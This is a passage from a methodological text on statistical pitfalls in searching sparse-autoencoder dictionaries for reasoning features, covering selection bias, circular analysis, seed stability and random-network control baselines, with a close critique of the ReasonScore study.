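Writing such sentences takes work, so a team must first choose a few candidates to write them for. So far, the invented search has used one dictionary, one score and one definition of backtracking, all fixed beforehand. Real teams train SAEs on several layers, try different scores and keep the combination that gives the best result. That result is likely to be overstated, even if every measurement was sound.

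### The best of several noisy results

Suppose a team compares $k$ equally good options, measures each with a standard error of $\sigma$, and picks the one with the highest measurement. On average, that measurement exceeds the option's true value by $c_k\sigma$, where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Options compared | 2 | 5 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
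|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_k$ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.07 | 2.51 |

How much this matters depends on $\sigma$. Suppose the invented team trains a dictionary on each of its model's 32 layers. Searching 2.1 million latents instead of 65,536 raises the largest $|z|$ among null latents only from about 4.45 to 5.15. With 20,000 independent sentences, those values correspond to correlations of 0.031 and 0.036. The Bonferroni threshold rises from 4.94 to 5.58 standard errors. These increases are small because the tail of the normal distribution falls off so steeply, and the candidate's correlation of 0.33 is still far above the threshold.

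It's a different matter if the team picks the layer by a small test. Say it takes the top candidate from each layer and measures its recall on 20 hand-labeled backtracking sentences. If the true recall is 30% in every layer, the best of the 32 will show about 52% on average, and on new sentences it will fall back to 30%. A small benchmark does the same. If a model has an even chance on each of 30 problems, its accuracy has a standard error of 9 points, and the best of 32 runs averages about 69%. (Both figures assume independent errors. Layers tested on the same sentences share some of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller.)

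Usually some layers really are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the true values vary between layers with standard deviation $\tau$, and both they and the errors are normally distributed, the expected true lead over the average layer is

$$\text{observed lead} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau$ = 5 points and $\sigma$ = 10 points, a layer that appears to be 20 points above average is really about 4 points above it. Choosing that layer is still sensible, but reporting the 20 points would overstate its advantage.

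### Choices that act like the choice of layer

A search for reasoning features involves many other decisions that a team can make after looking at results:

- the search score, since correlation, AUC and average precision rank latents differently;
- maximum or mean pooling;
- the activation level above which a latent counts as active;
- the number of tokens around a cue that count as part of the step;
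- the definition of the step, such as whether giving up without a new plan is backtracking;
- the dictionary, including its size, its sparsity and the random seed used in training;
- the steering strength.

Four scores, two pooling rules, three activation levels, three windows and two definitions already make 144 combinations for each dictionary. Many give similar results, so they amount to far fewer independent attempts. But picking the best of even ten independent attempts inflates the result by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

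Neuroscientists who record brain responses face the same problem. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes an early study that stated, with unusual openness, that its time windows "were chosen after inspection of difference waves". More often, researchers alternate between plotting and testing for months until they no longer know which came first. The same article uses "vibration" to mean how much an effect changes with arbitrary analysis options. The invented team could measure this by reporting its candidate's score under all 144 combinations, not just the best one.

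### Circular analysis

The clearest account of this problem comes from brain imaging, where a scan measures activity at around 100,000 points, called voxels. Researchers commonly select the voxels that respond to their experiment and then analyze those voxels in more detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called using the same data for both steps "double dipping". Double dipping distorts the results unless the second test would be independent of the selection if there were no effect.

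They demonstrated it with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They trained a classifier on the odd scanning runs and tested it on the even ones, but they had first used all the runs to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. The classifier recognized both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also dropped to chance, so the circular analysis had produced that effect. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant, so that effect was real but smaller than it had first appeared.

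A feature search can fail in the same way. Suppose the invented team labels 100 of its 200 traces correct and 100 incorrect, and no latent has anything to do with correctness. The 20 latents that correlate most strongly with the labels will still have correlations averaging about 0.27 in magnitude. The team then splits the traces in half and builds a classifier that adds up the 20 activations, with plus and minus signs learned from the first half. If the latents are independent, the classifier will be right on almost 90% of the traces in the second half, because the team used all 200 traces to choose the latents.

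Correcting for multiple tests during selection doesn't remove the bias that comes from reusing the same data. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then compared A with B in the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, the region responded significantly more to A than to B at the 0.05 level. Voxels at the edge of the region were selected partly because noise had raised their response to A. Similarly, if a team selects latents that are more active in backtracking than in calculation, and then uses the same sentences to test whether they are more active in backtracking than in checking, the result will be biased toward yes.

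*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a less obvious case. Researchers find no overall change in the activity of a group of neurons, so they split the neurons by initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some of these were quiet in the first measurement only by chance, and their activity would have risen anyway.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also found that 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one circular analysis. Another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or beside the main point. They argued that the practice persisted because circularity is "the error that beautifies results", and authors, reviewers and editors all tend to like better-looking results.

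### Nested selection on separate traces

The remedy is to make every choice without the data that will test it. For the invented team this means three groups of traces:

1. On the search set, it ranks the latents of every dictionary under every combination of settings it wants to consider.
2. On the selection set, it compares the leading candidates and settles on a layer, a score, a threshold, a steering strength and a short list.
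3. It writes all of this down.
4. It runs the frozen analysis once on the confirmation set and reports that result.

The winner's result on the selection set is still too high, for the reason given above, so only the fourth step gives a fair estimate. If the team is disappointed by that estimate, changes the threshold and tries again, the confirmation set becomes a second selection set, and the team needs new traces for confirmation.

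A team with few traces can use nested cross-validation instead. It divides its 200 traces into five groups of 40, repeats steps 1 to 3 from scratch on 160 traces, and tests on the remaining 40. It does this five times so that each group is tested once. The average of the five test scores is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works, but not of how well any particular latent works, because each round may choose a different one. If the five rounds pick five unrelated latents from four layers, the team has a method that predicts backtracking but has not identified a single backtracking latent.

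Shuffling the labels can also correct for these choices, but the team has to repeat every choice in each shuffle and record the best result over all layers, scores and thresholds, not just over the latents of the layer it finally chose.

### The ReasonScore study

Galichin and colleagues ran one of the best-known searches for reasoning features. Their search is a useful case because they describe each choice clearly enough for readers to see which results depend on which data.

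The search starts from the ten cue expressions listed earlier. Galichin and colleagues took the words most typical of DeepSeek-R1's traces, removed those that are common in books, and picked by hand the ones that seemed to express reasoning. They kept "but" although it was too common to pass the filter, and counted "but" and "another" only when capitalized, because the lowercase forms mostly appeared outside reasoning transitions.

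Their score, ReasonScore, compares a latent's activation near these words with its activation elsewhere. "Near" means from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. Let $\mu_i^{+}$ be the average activation of latent $i$ in these windows and $\mu_i^{-}$ its average in the rest of the text. Then

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} p_i(r)\log p_i(r).$$

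The first fraction is the latent's share of all activation near the ten words, and the second is its share elsewhere. $p_i(r)$ is the share of the latent's own activation near the ten words that belongs to word $r$, after averaging over that word's occurrences. The entropy $H_i$ is 1 if the latent responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. With the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.7, a latent that responds equally to five words keeps 78% of its first term, one that responds equally to two keeps 43%, and one that responds only to "wait" keeps none of it.

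This improves on a plain keyword search, but a latent that responds to the whole family of words, regardless of how the sentence uses them, still gets the full score. Latents with a lot of activation overall also tend to score higher. For example, a latent that accounts for 1% of the activation near the words and 0.5% elsewhere scores higher than one that accounts for 0.1% near the words and none elsewhere.

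They computed the score on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces for the 65,536 latents of their layer-19 dictionary. From there the selection went as follows:

| Step | Latents left | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.3% by ReasonScore | 200 | A number that people could read through |
| Reading by hand | 46 | Examples that fit uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and a matching effect on the predicted words |
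| Steering | 10 | Nine raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least 0.5 points, and one made answers much shorter |

They steered by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, scaled to twice the latent's maximum activation. They had also chosen this multiplier on MATH-500, by trying values from 1 to 8 with ten latents. They tested the final ten latents on MATH-500 again and on two new benchmarks, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions). The model answered each problem four times, and they scored its most common answer. The results table covers seven of the ten latents.

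| Latent | AIME 2024, solved of 30 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per answer, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16 | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 3942 (chosen for short answers) | 17 | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |
| 4395 | 17 | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16441 | 18 | 95.0% | 54.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 17 | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 25953 | 18 | 94.2% | 53.0% | 4,200 |
| 46691 | 17 | 94.2% | 54.0% | 4,200 |
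| 61104 | 20 | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |

The study's summary cites gains of 13.4 points on AIME, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA, with traces up to 20.5% longer. These are the best values in each column of the results table, and they come from different latents. Latent 4395 gained the 2.2 points, while latent 16778 had the 20.5% longer traces but gained only 0.8 points. Latent 61104, which gained the 13.4 points on AIME, shortened the traces on all three benchmarks. The study reports that seven of the ten latents consistently improved both accuracy and reasoning depth, but in the table only five increased both accuracy and trace length on every benchmark.

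### How large the gains are compared with chance

The 13.4 points on AIME are four problems out of 30. Even if steering fixed four problems and spoiled none, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, and this result is the best of at least seven attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that accuracy on small benchmarks like AIME had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored from 30% to 70% across runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Those figures are for single answers. Voting over four answers reduces the variation, but chance could still easily produce a difference of four problems.

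The selection rule on MATH-500 is also weak. A gain of 0.5 points is 2.5 problems out of 500, so in practice the rule requires at least three more correct answers. An accuracy of 93% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.1 points, but this overstates the noise between two runs on the same problems, because the model solves most of them every time. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems and always gets the same result on the rest. The difference between two runs without steering would then have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the second run would beat the first by at least three problems about a quarter of the time. At that rate, about 12 of 46 latents with no effect would pass, compared with the nine that the study found.

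Testing the winners on MATH-500 again is partly circular, because the same problems had already been used to choose the steering strength and the short list. The second round took four answers per problem rather than one, so much of the randomness in the answers was probably new, but a latent that happens to suit these 500 problems would do well both times.

AIME and GPQA are better evidence because they played no part in choosing the ten latents. All six latents in the table that had been chosen for accuracy beat the unsteered model on both. But they were all compared with the same unsteered run, and an unlucky run would make every latent look good. Even latent 3942, which did worse on the other two benchmarks, solved one more AIME problem than the unsteered model. If steering did nothing, there would still be about an 11% chance that at least six of the nine chosen latents would beat the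 shared baseline on both benchmarks. The results therefore somewhat favor a real effect, probably a small one. Several unsteered runs would have removed much of the doubt.

The baseline is also inconsistent. In another experiment, Galichin and colleagues banned the ten cue expressions from the model's output, and accuracy on AIME fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, and to 48.6% when they banned ten random words instead. They report single-answer accuracy for this experiment, yet the baseline figures for all three benchmarks are identical to those they report for voting over four answers. If the figures come from single answers, part of the gain from steering may be due to voting, and if they come from voting, the word ban looks more harmful than it was.

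### Results that the selection did not affect

Other parts of the study hold up better. Galichin and colleagues chose layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model, because earlier research suggested that models hold much of their knowledge around there, rather than trying many layers and keeping the best. They also trained SAEs on five other layers and looked for latents with similar activations on reasoning text. Between 33.5% (layer 13) and 60.5% (layer 23) of the 200 top latents had a close match, compared with 15% to 41% of 100 random latents. So many of the top latents are not peculiar to layer 19. The matches are weak evidence that these latents represent reasoning, because a latent for a common word would probably have matches in other layers too. Galichin and colleagues also found latents with similar activation patterns in a second reasoning model, from the Nemotron family.

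Their comparison between models is the strongest evidence that the latents have something to do with reasoning training. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model from which the reasoning model was made, using ordinary text. Then they continued its training on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model's activations, or on both. A latent counted as present if the new dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.)

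| SAE trained on | Top 200 present | 46 verified latents present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Ordinary model, reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| Both, adding the traces first | 78% | 60% |
| Both, adding the model first | 73% | 51% |

The jump from 4% to more than 50% is far too large to be chance, and nobody had chosen the 46 latents to produce it. The third row is a control showing that reasoning text alone doesn't produce the latents. But the reasoning training may have rotated directions that the ordinary model already had, and the 0.7 threshold would then miss them, a limitation noted in the study. The comparison also doesn't separate reasoning from its vocabulary, since the training also taught the model when to write "wait".

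### A study that chose on one set and reported on another

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* made even more choices but kept most of them separate from its final results. It studies what reasoning models learn that their base models lack. For each of nine reasoning models, the researchers trained 60 very small SAEs on activations averaged over each sentence, one for every combination of six layers and ten dictionary sizes from 5 to 50 latents.

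The model o4-mini wrote a title and description for each latent in these dictionaries from 200 of that latent's sentences. GPT-4.1-mini then graded whether the descriptions made it possible to recognize a latent's sentences, how well sentences fit their category, and whether the categories differed from one another. The researchers rescaled each grade so that the worst of a model's 60 dictionaries got 0 and the best got 1. The rescaled grades can therefore rank dictionaries but can't show whether the best one is good. The researchers chose a dictionary of 5 to 15 latents, near the point where adding more stopped helping much, instead of simply taking the one with the highest score.

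The study also compared its judges with 400 human annotations. The judge that marked answers to mathematics problems agreed closely with them (kappa 0.88). Agreement was only 0.45 to 0.52 for the three judges of the dictionaries, so the choice among the 60 was fairly noisy. A person also wrote titles for the 15 latents of one dictionary without seeing the model's titles. Eight matched, six matched partly and one didn't. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the subject, as in "Calculate physical properties", while the model tended to describe a mental operation, as in "Applying Known Formulas". The study describes the model's titles as more insightful, but a language model asked to find a "cognitive function" may also find one in sentences that share only a subject.

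The main result doesn't depend on the category titles. For each category, the researchers trained a vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and they add a vector at some of the points where the reasoning model would have continued differently, using the dictionary to choose which one. They trained three sets of vectors per model and kept the one that worked best on problems held out from training. They tested only that set on the three benchmarks in the results, one of which was a new sample of 1,000 problems. The best of three scores is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, but this inflates only the holdout score, which is not the one they report.

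For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. In two of these models, replacing the chosen category with a random one lowered the figure from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. For four models trained to imitate another model's traces, the hybrid closed an average of about 8.5% of the gap. (The study's average of 11% includes a fifth model, QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.) The hybrid closed almost none of the gap for one of the four imitation-trained models, the distilled Llama model that Galichin and colleagues searched. This fits their finding that its reasoning latents are missing from the base model.

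### Whether a retrained dictionary contains the same latents

Even with clean selection, a candidate comes from a single dictionary. SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so a different seed gives a different dictionary. The base-model study retrained one of its dictionaries, which had 15 latents, using five seeds. For every two runs, it paired the latents to maximize overall similarity and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the latents matched, or 14 of 15.

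However, 0.7 may be an easy threshold here. The study reports elsewhere that different latents within the same dictionary usually had cosine similarities near 1, which is why it dropped them as a measure of independence. If that was true of this dictionary, even wrongly paired latents would often have passed. Comparing which sentences activate the paired latents would be a better test.

Agreement is much lower in large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other dictionary. With about 33,000 latents on a much smaller model, 42% did. When they trained nine seeds on that smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other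 eight dictionaries. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Some latents without a counterpart had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a convincing interpretation doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear under another seed.

How often a latent reappears varies between latents and between kinds of SAE, so the 30% isn't a general rate. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, a small older model, and measured how often each latent of one dictionary reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% at most 5% of the time. They matched only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match as well, which partly explains the higher figures. In dictionaries with ReLU and a sparsity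 penalty, the type that Galichin and colleagues used, between 76% and 81% of latents almost always reappeared, but these dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the latents that don't reappear are active less often, and that removing them does little harm to the reconstruction. Automatic descriptions of these unstable latents mention a "substring" in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. Taken together, though, the unstable latents of one dictionary cover nearly the same part of the activation space as those of another, so they aren't just noise. The two sets are like differently rotated axes for the same plane. In an artificial example with 100 known directions, the SAEs reliably found the 80 independent ones, while the 20 that shared a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

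A statement such as "latent 61104 represents uncertainty" is therefore a statement about one training run. The number has no meaning in another dictionary, which may not contain an equivalent latent. The closest estimate of stability for the 46 verified latents is that 51% to 60% of them were present when the SAE's training ended on the reasoning model and reasoning traces. This probably underestimates their stability, because those SAEs were first trained on a different model. The interpretation of latent 61104 also depends on the method. People who looked at its top examples saw uncertainty, while GPT-4o classified it as conceptual elaboration based on the effects of steering.

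An unstable latent can still be useful. If its activation predicts backtracking in new traces, it does so whether or not another seed would have produced it. But the team can't claim that the model itself contains this particular unit. To support that claim, it could train three more dictionaries with new seeds, repeat the whole search in each, and check whether the top candidates are active in the same sentences. A latent that reappears 95% of the time has an 86% chance of appearing in all three, while one that reappears 5% of the time will almost never do so. The team has to report all four searches, since picking the best seed is another choice made after seeing results.

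## Searches run where there is nothing to find

A candidate can appear in four dictionaries and still have nothing to do with reasoning, since a latent for the word "wait" would probably appear in all of them. Another check is to run the whole search, from training the SAE to naming the top latents, on a system that cannot contain a reasoning feature, such as a network with random weights, which has never learned to backtrack.

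If the search returns an equally good candidate in a control system with no reasoning to find, then the original finding is not evidence of reasoning, although the original candidate could still be real. If the search finds nothing in the control system, the team has ruled out only the explanations that would have produced a candidate there too.

### The dead salmon

In the best-known control of this kind, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They looked for voxels more active during the photographs than during rest, using an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001 and requiring at least three voxels together. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues report a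 cluster of 81 cubic millimeters in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 of them would fall below p = 0.001 by chance alone. The clusters disappeared when the researchers controlled either the false discovery rate or the chance of any false positive, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

Standard corrections for multiple comparisons completely removed the false result from the salmon scan. The study therefore showed the danger of omitting these corrections, not that brain imaging is unreliable. Many researchers omitted them at the time. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had used them.

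### A random network and 300 film-review sentences

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They then tested whether the principal components of these averages (the directions in which they vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction would remove these results.

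A correction would not remove their second result, that a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This result isn't luck, because the random network receives the actual words, whereas the dead salmon had no information about the photographs. Each word still has its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without making them all alike, so a classifier can learn that "wonderful" indicates positive sentiment.

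The paper therefore proposes a different baseline. The researcher repeats the analysis on many randomized copies of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value has the same form as in the permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffles. With 100 random networks per task, the results were:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
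|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences, BERT | All layers far better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places, Pythia-160m | Far better | Final layers significantly better |

In the last task, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the token vectors fed into the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the activations after all the random layers still explained about 38%, so most of the apparent "world model" was already in the embeddings.

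BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result, because averaging over all tokens discards much of what a trained network adds, such as which word a "not" applies to. The paper overstates the test's protection when it concludes that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain after full randomization. At the 5% level, about one random network in twenty would still pass, and more would if the researcher tested several layers without correcting for multiple comparisons.

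The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail. In the invented search, they would look like this:

- **Estimation error**: the result depends on the sample or the seed, or lacks a correction. A latent that ranks first by luck is an example.
- **Misspecification**: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If the model represents backtracking by a combination of many directions, no single latent will describe it well.
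- **Non-identifiability**: incompatible explanations fit equally well. The team's totals of 120 and 196 active sentences fit both a "wait" latent and a backtracking latent.
- **A measured quantity that does not match the claim**: the team measures a correlation with backtracking labels and reports that the model uses the latent to backtrack.

The random BERT combines the first and last of these problems. Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches between measurement and claim. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. Its example is a toy network that copies its input to two nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that uses only the first node predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only the second, so observing more inputs can't distinguish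 them. Setting each node by hand shows that both explanations are incomplete, because either node alone can make the output 1. Only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts every result.

### Interpretable latents in untrained models

SAEs trained on random networks also produce latents that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. A language model described 100 latents per SAE from examples. It then judged, from each description alone, whether the tokens marked in other examples were the ones that activated the latent.

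In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers. In the smallest, the randomized versions scored lower. In another control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that two occurrences of "wait" had nothing in common. Descriptions then worked at about chance level.

That last control suggests that the latents of random networks respond to particular tokens. As long as "wait" always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can find a latent for "wait", and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while latents in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

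A high interpretability score for a candidate is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything relevant. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in their measure of spread, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs did much better on trained networks than on random ones. A knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, which may be why an untrained network doesn't produce a similar latent. Backtracking is probably an intermediate case, since a telltale word often accompanies it but isn't enough to define it.

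### Dictionaries with random parts

A different control keeps the trained language model and randomizes the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three kinds. (Galichin and Dontsov, who led the ReasonScore search, both worked on this study.)

- In the frozen-decoder dictionary, every latent has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder.
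- In the soft-frozen dictionary, training may adjust the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder dictionary, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which text activates a latent. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The researchers compared these with ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. Probing means predicting a property of a text, such as its topic, language or sentiment, from the best one or five latents. Guessing scores 0.50.

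| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test had a language model describe 200 latents per dictionary and use each description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of the passages activated it. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

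Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. In their summary, they compare baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing with 0.72 for trained SAEs on both tasks, but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No random dictionary in the table achieves both scores. Across all layers and SAE types, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even though each comparison used only three seeds.

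The editing test is also informative at only one of the three layers, layer 12. The test replaces a city's latents with those of another city, say Paris with Tokyo, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On the other two layers, every dictionary, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. On layer 12, the soft-frozen dictionary was the only one to keep up with the trained ones.

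A soft-frozen dictionary still has a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues show that the 0.8 limit makes it practically impossible for a latent to align closely with a given feature, but a latent may not need to align closely to be useful. Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves much less room to learn, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68, so learning within the limit explains only part of the result.

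Of the three, the frozen encoder is the most relevant to a search, because a search ranks latents by their activations and the other two dictionaries learn those without constraint. In single-latent probing, dictionaries with frozen, random encoder directions achieved 61% to 80% of the trained dictionaries' improvement over guessing, depending on the layer and SAE type. Training the encoder clearly helps, but most of the improvement doesn't require it.

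A correction for multiple tests doesn't remove this kind of luck. Among tens of thousands of random directions in a trained model's activation space, some will happen to align partly with whatever the model represents. A latent that aligns with backtracking by chance will also predict backtracking in new traces, so a confirmation set won't reveal that the alignment is accidental. As with an unstable latent, the team can use it as a predictor but can't claim it as one of the model's own units.

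The study also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the ones they recovered were nearly all among the most common. The fourth type recovered 43%. A search of the dictionary can therefore fail to find a rare reasoning step even if the model represents it.

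### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A researcher can also make up a meaningless label instead of randomizing the network or the dictionary. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for classifiers that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. A classifier can do this only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. They defined a classifier's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

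| Classifier | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two look equally good on the real task, but the neural network would have done almost as well on nonsense.

Controls can also test for cues other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its classifiers distinguish successful from failed states in a model's written reasoning, which they could do just by recognizing a state's position and learning the success rate there. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers at the main layers beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model,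 so they use more than position.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another. On a task with a 50% baseline, its control classifiers stayed within 0.2 points of it, while the real classifiers were almost perfect.

Choosing the best of 65,536 latents also gives a search a lot of freedom, even though the search doesn't train a classifier. The invented team could draw up an arbitrary list of ten equally common words that together occur in 2% of sentences, and search for latents that match "contains a word from the list". If the dictionary has a latent for each word, the best one will have a correlation of 0.31, only slightly below the 0.33 of the team's candidate.

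*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks can be trivial and unlike natural language, since the best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that accuracy on the control task depends only on the classifier, and finds that the accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a random model. The score therefore also reflects how easily words can be recognized in the activations. This is less of a problem for a reasoning search, because the team wants to know how well word recognition alone can do, whatever makes it possible. But the list should resemble real cues in number and frequency, or the comparison will be too easy or too hard.

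### Which null to use in a reasoning search

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing a null by the question and reporting the choice. Four of them suit a search for reasoning features:

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Model, dictionary and text | Could chance produce this score? |
| Random weights, new SAE | Text and labels | Could the words alone produce it? |
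| Random dictionary | Trained model, text and labels | Would arbitrary directions do as well? |
| Base model before reasoning training, new SAE | Text, labels and ordinary language ability | Did reasoning training add anything? |

In each case the team has to repeat the full search and record the highest score in the dictionary. Shuffling labels takes almost no compute. The other methods usually require training new SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours on one GPU for each of theirs. At that rate, training SAEs on twenty random networks would take ten days on one GPU, and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

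The random-weights null is easy to misread. Suppose the random network's dictionary contains a latent for "wait", and that latent has a correlation of 0.48 with the true backtracking labels, compared with 0.33 for the candidate. The candidate fails, even if it responds to backtracking and ignores the word. The failure shows only that "wait" predicts backtracking fairly well.

Hewitt and Liang found that classifiers identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer. By accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that its classifier relied less on recognizing words and more on something the layer had learned.

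Passing the random-network test doesn't prove much either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such artifacts "a low bar". Suppose a latent responds to phrases like "wait, that's wrong" and is active in 150 sentences, 140 of which backtrack. Its correlation with backtracking is 0.57, well above that of the random network's "wait" latent. The trained model has learned to combine words into a phrase, which a random network can't easily do, but this is still far from reasoning.

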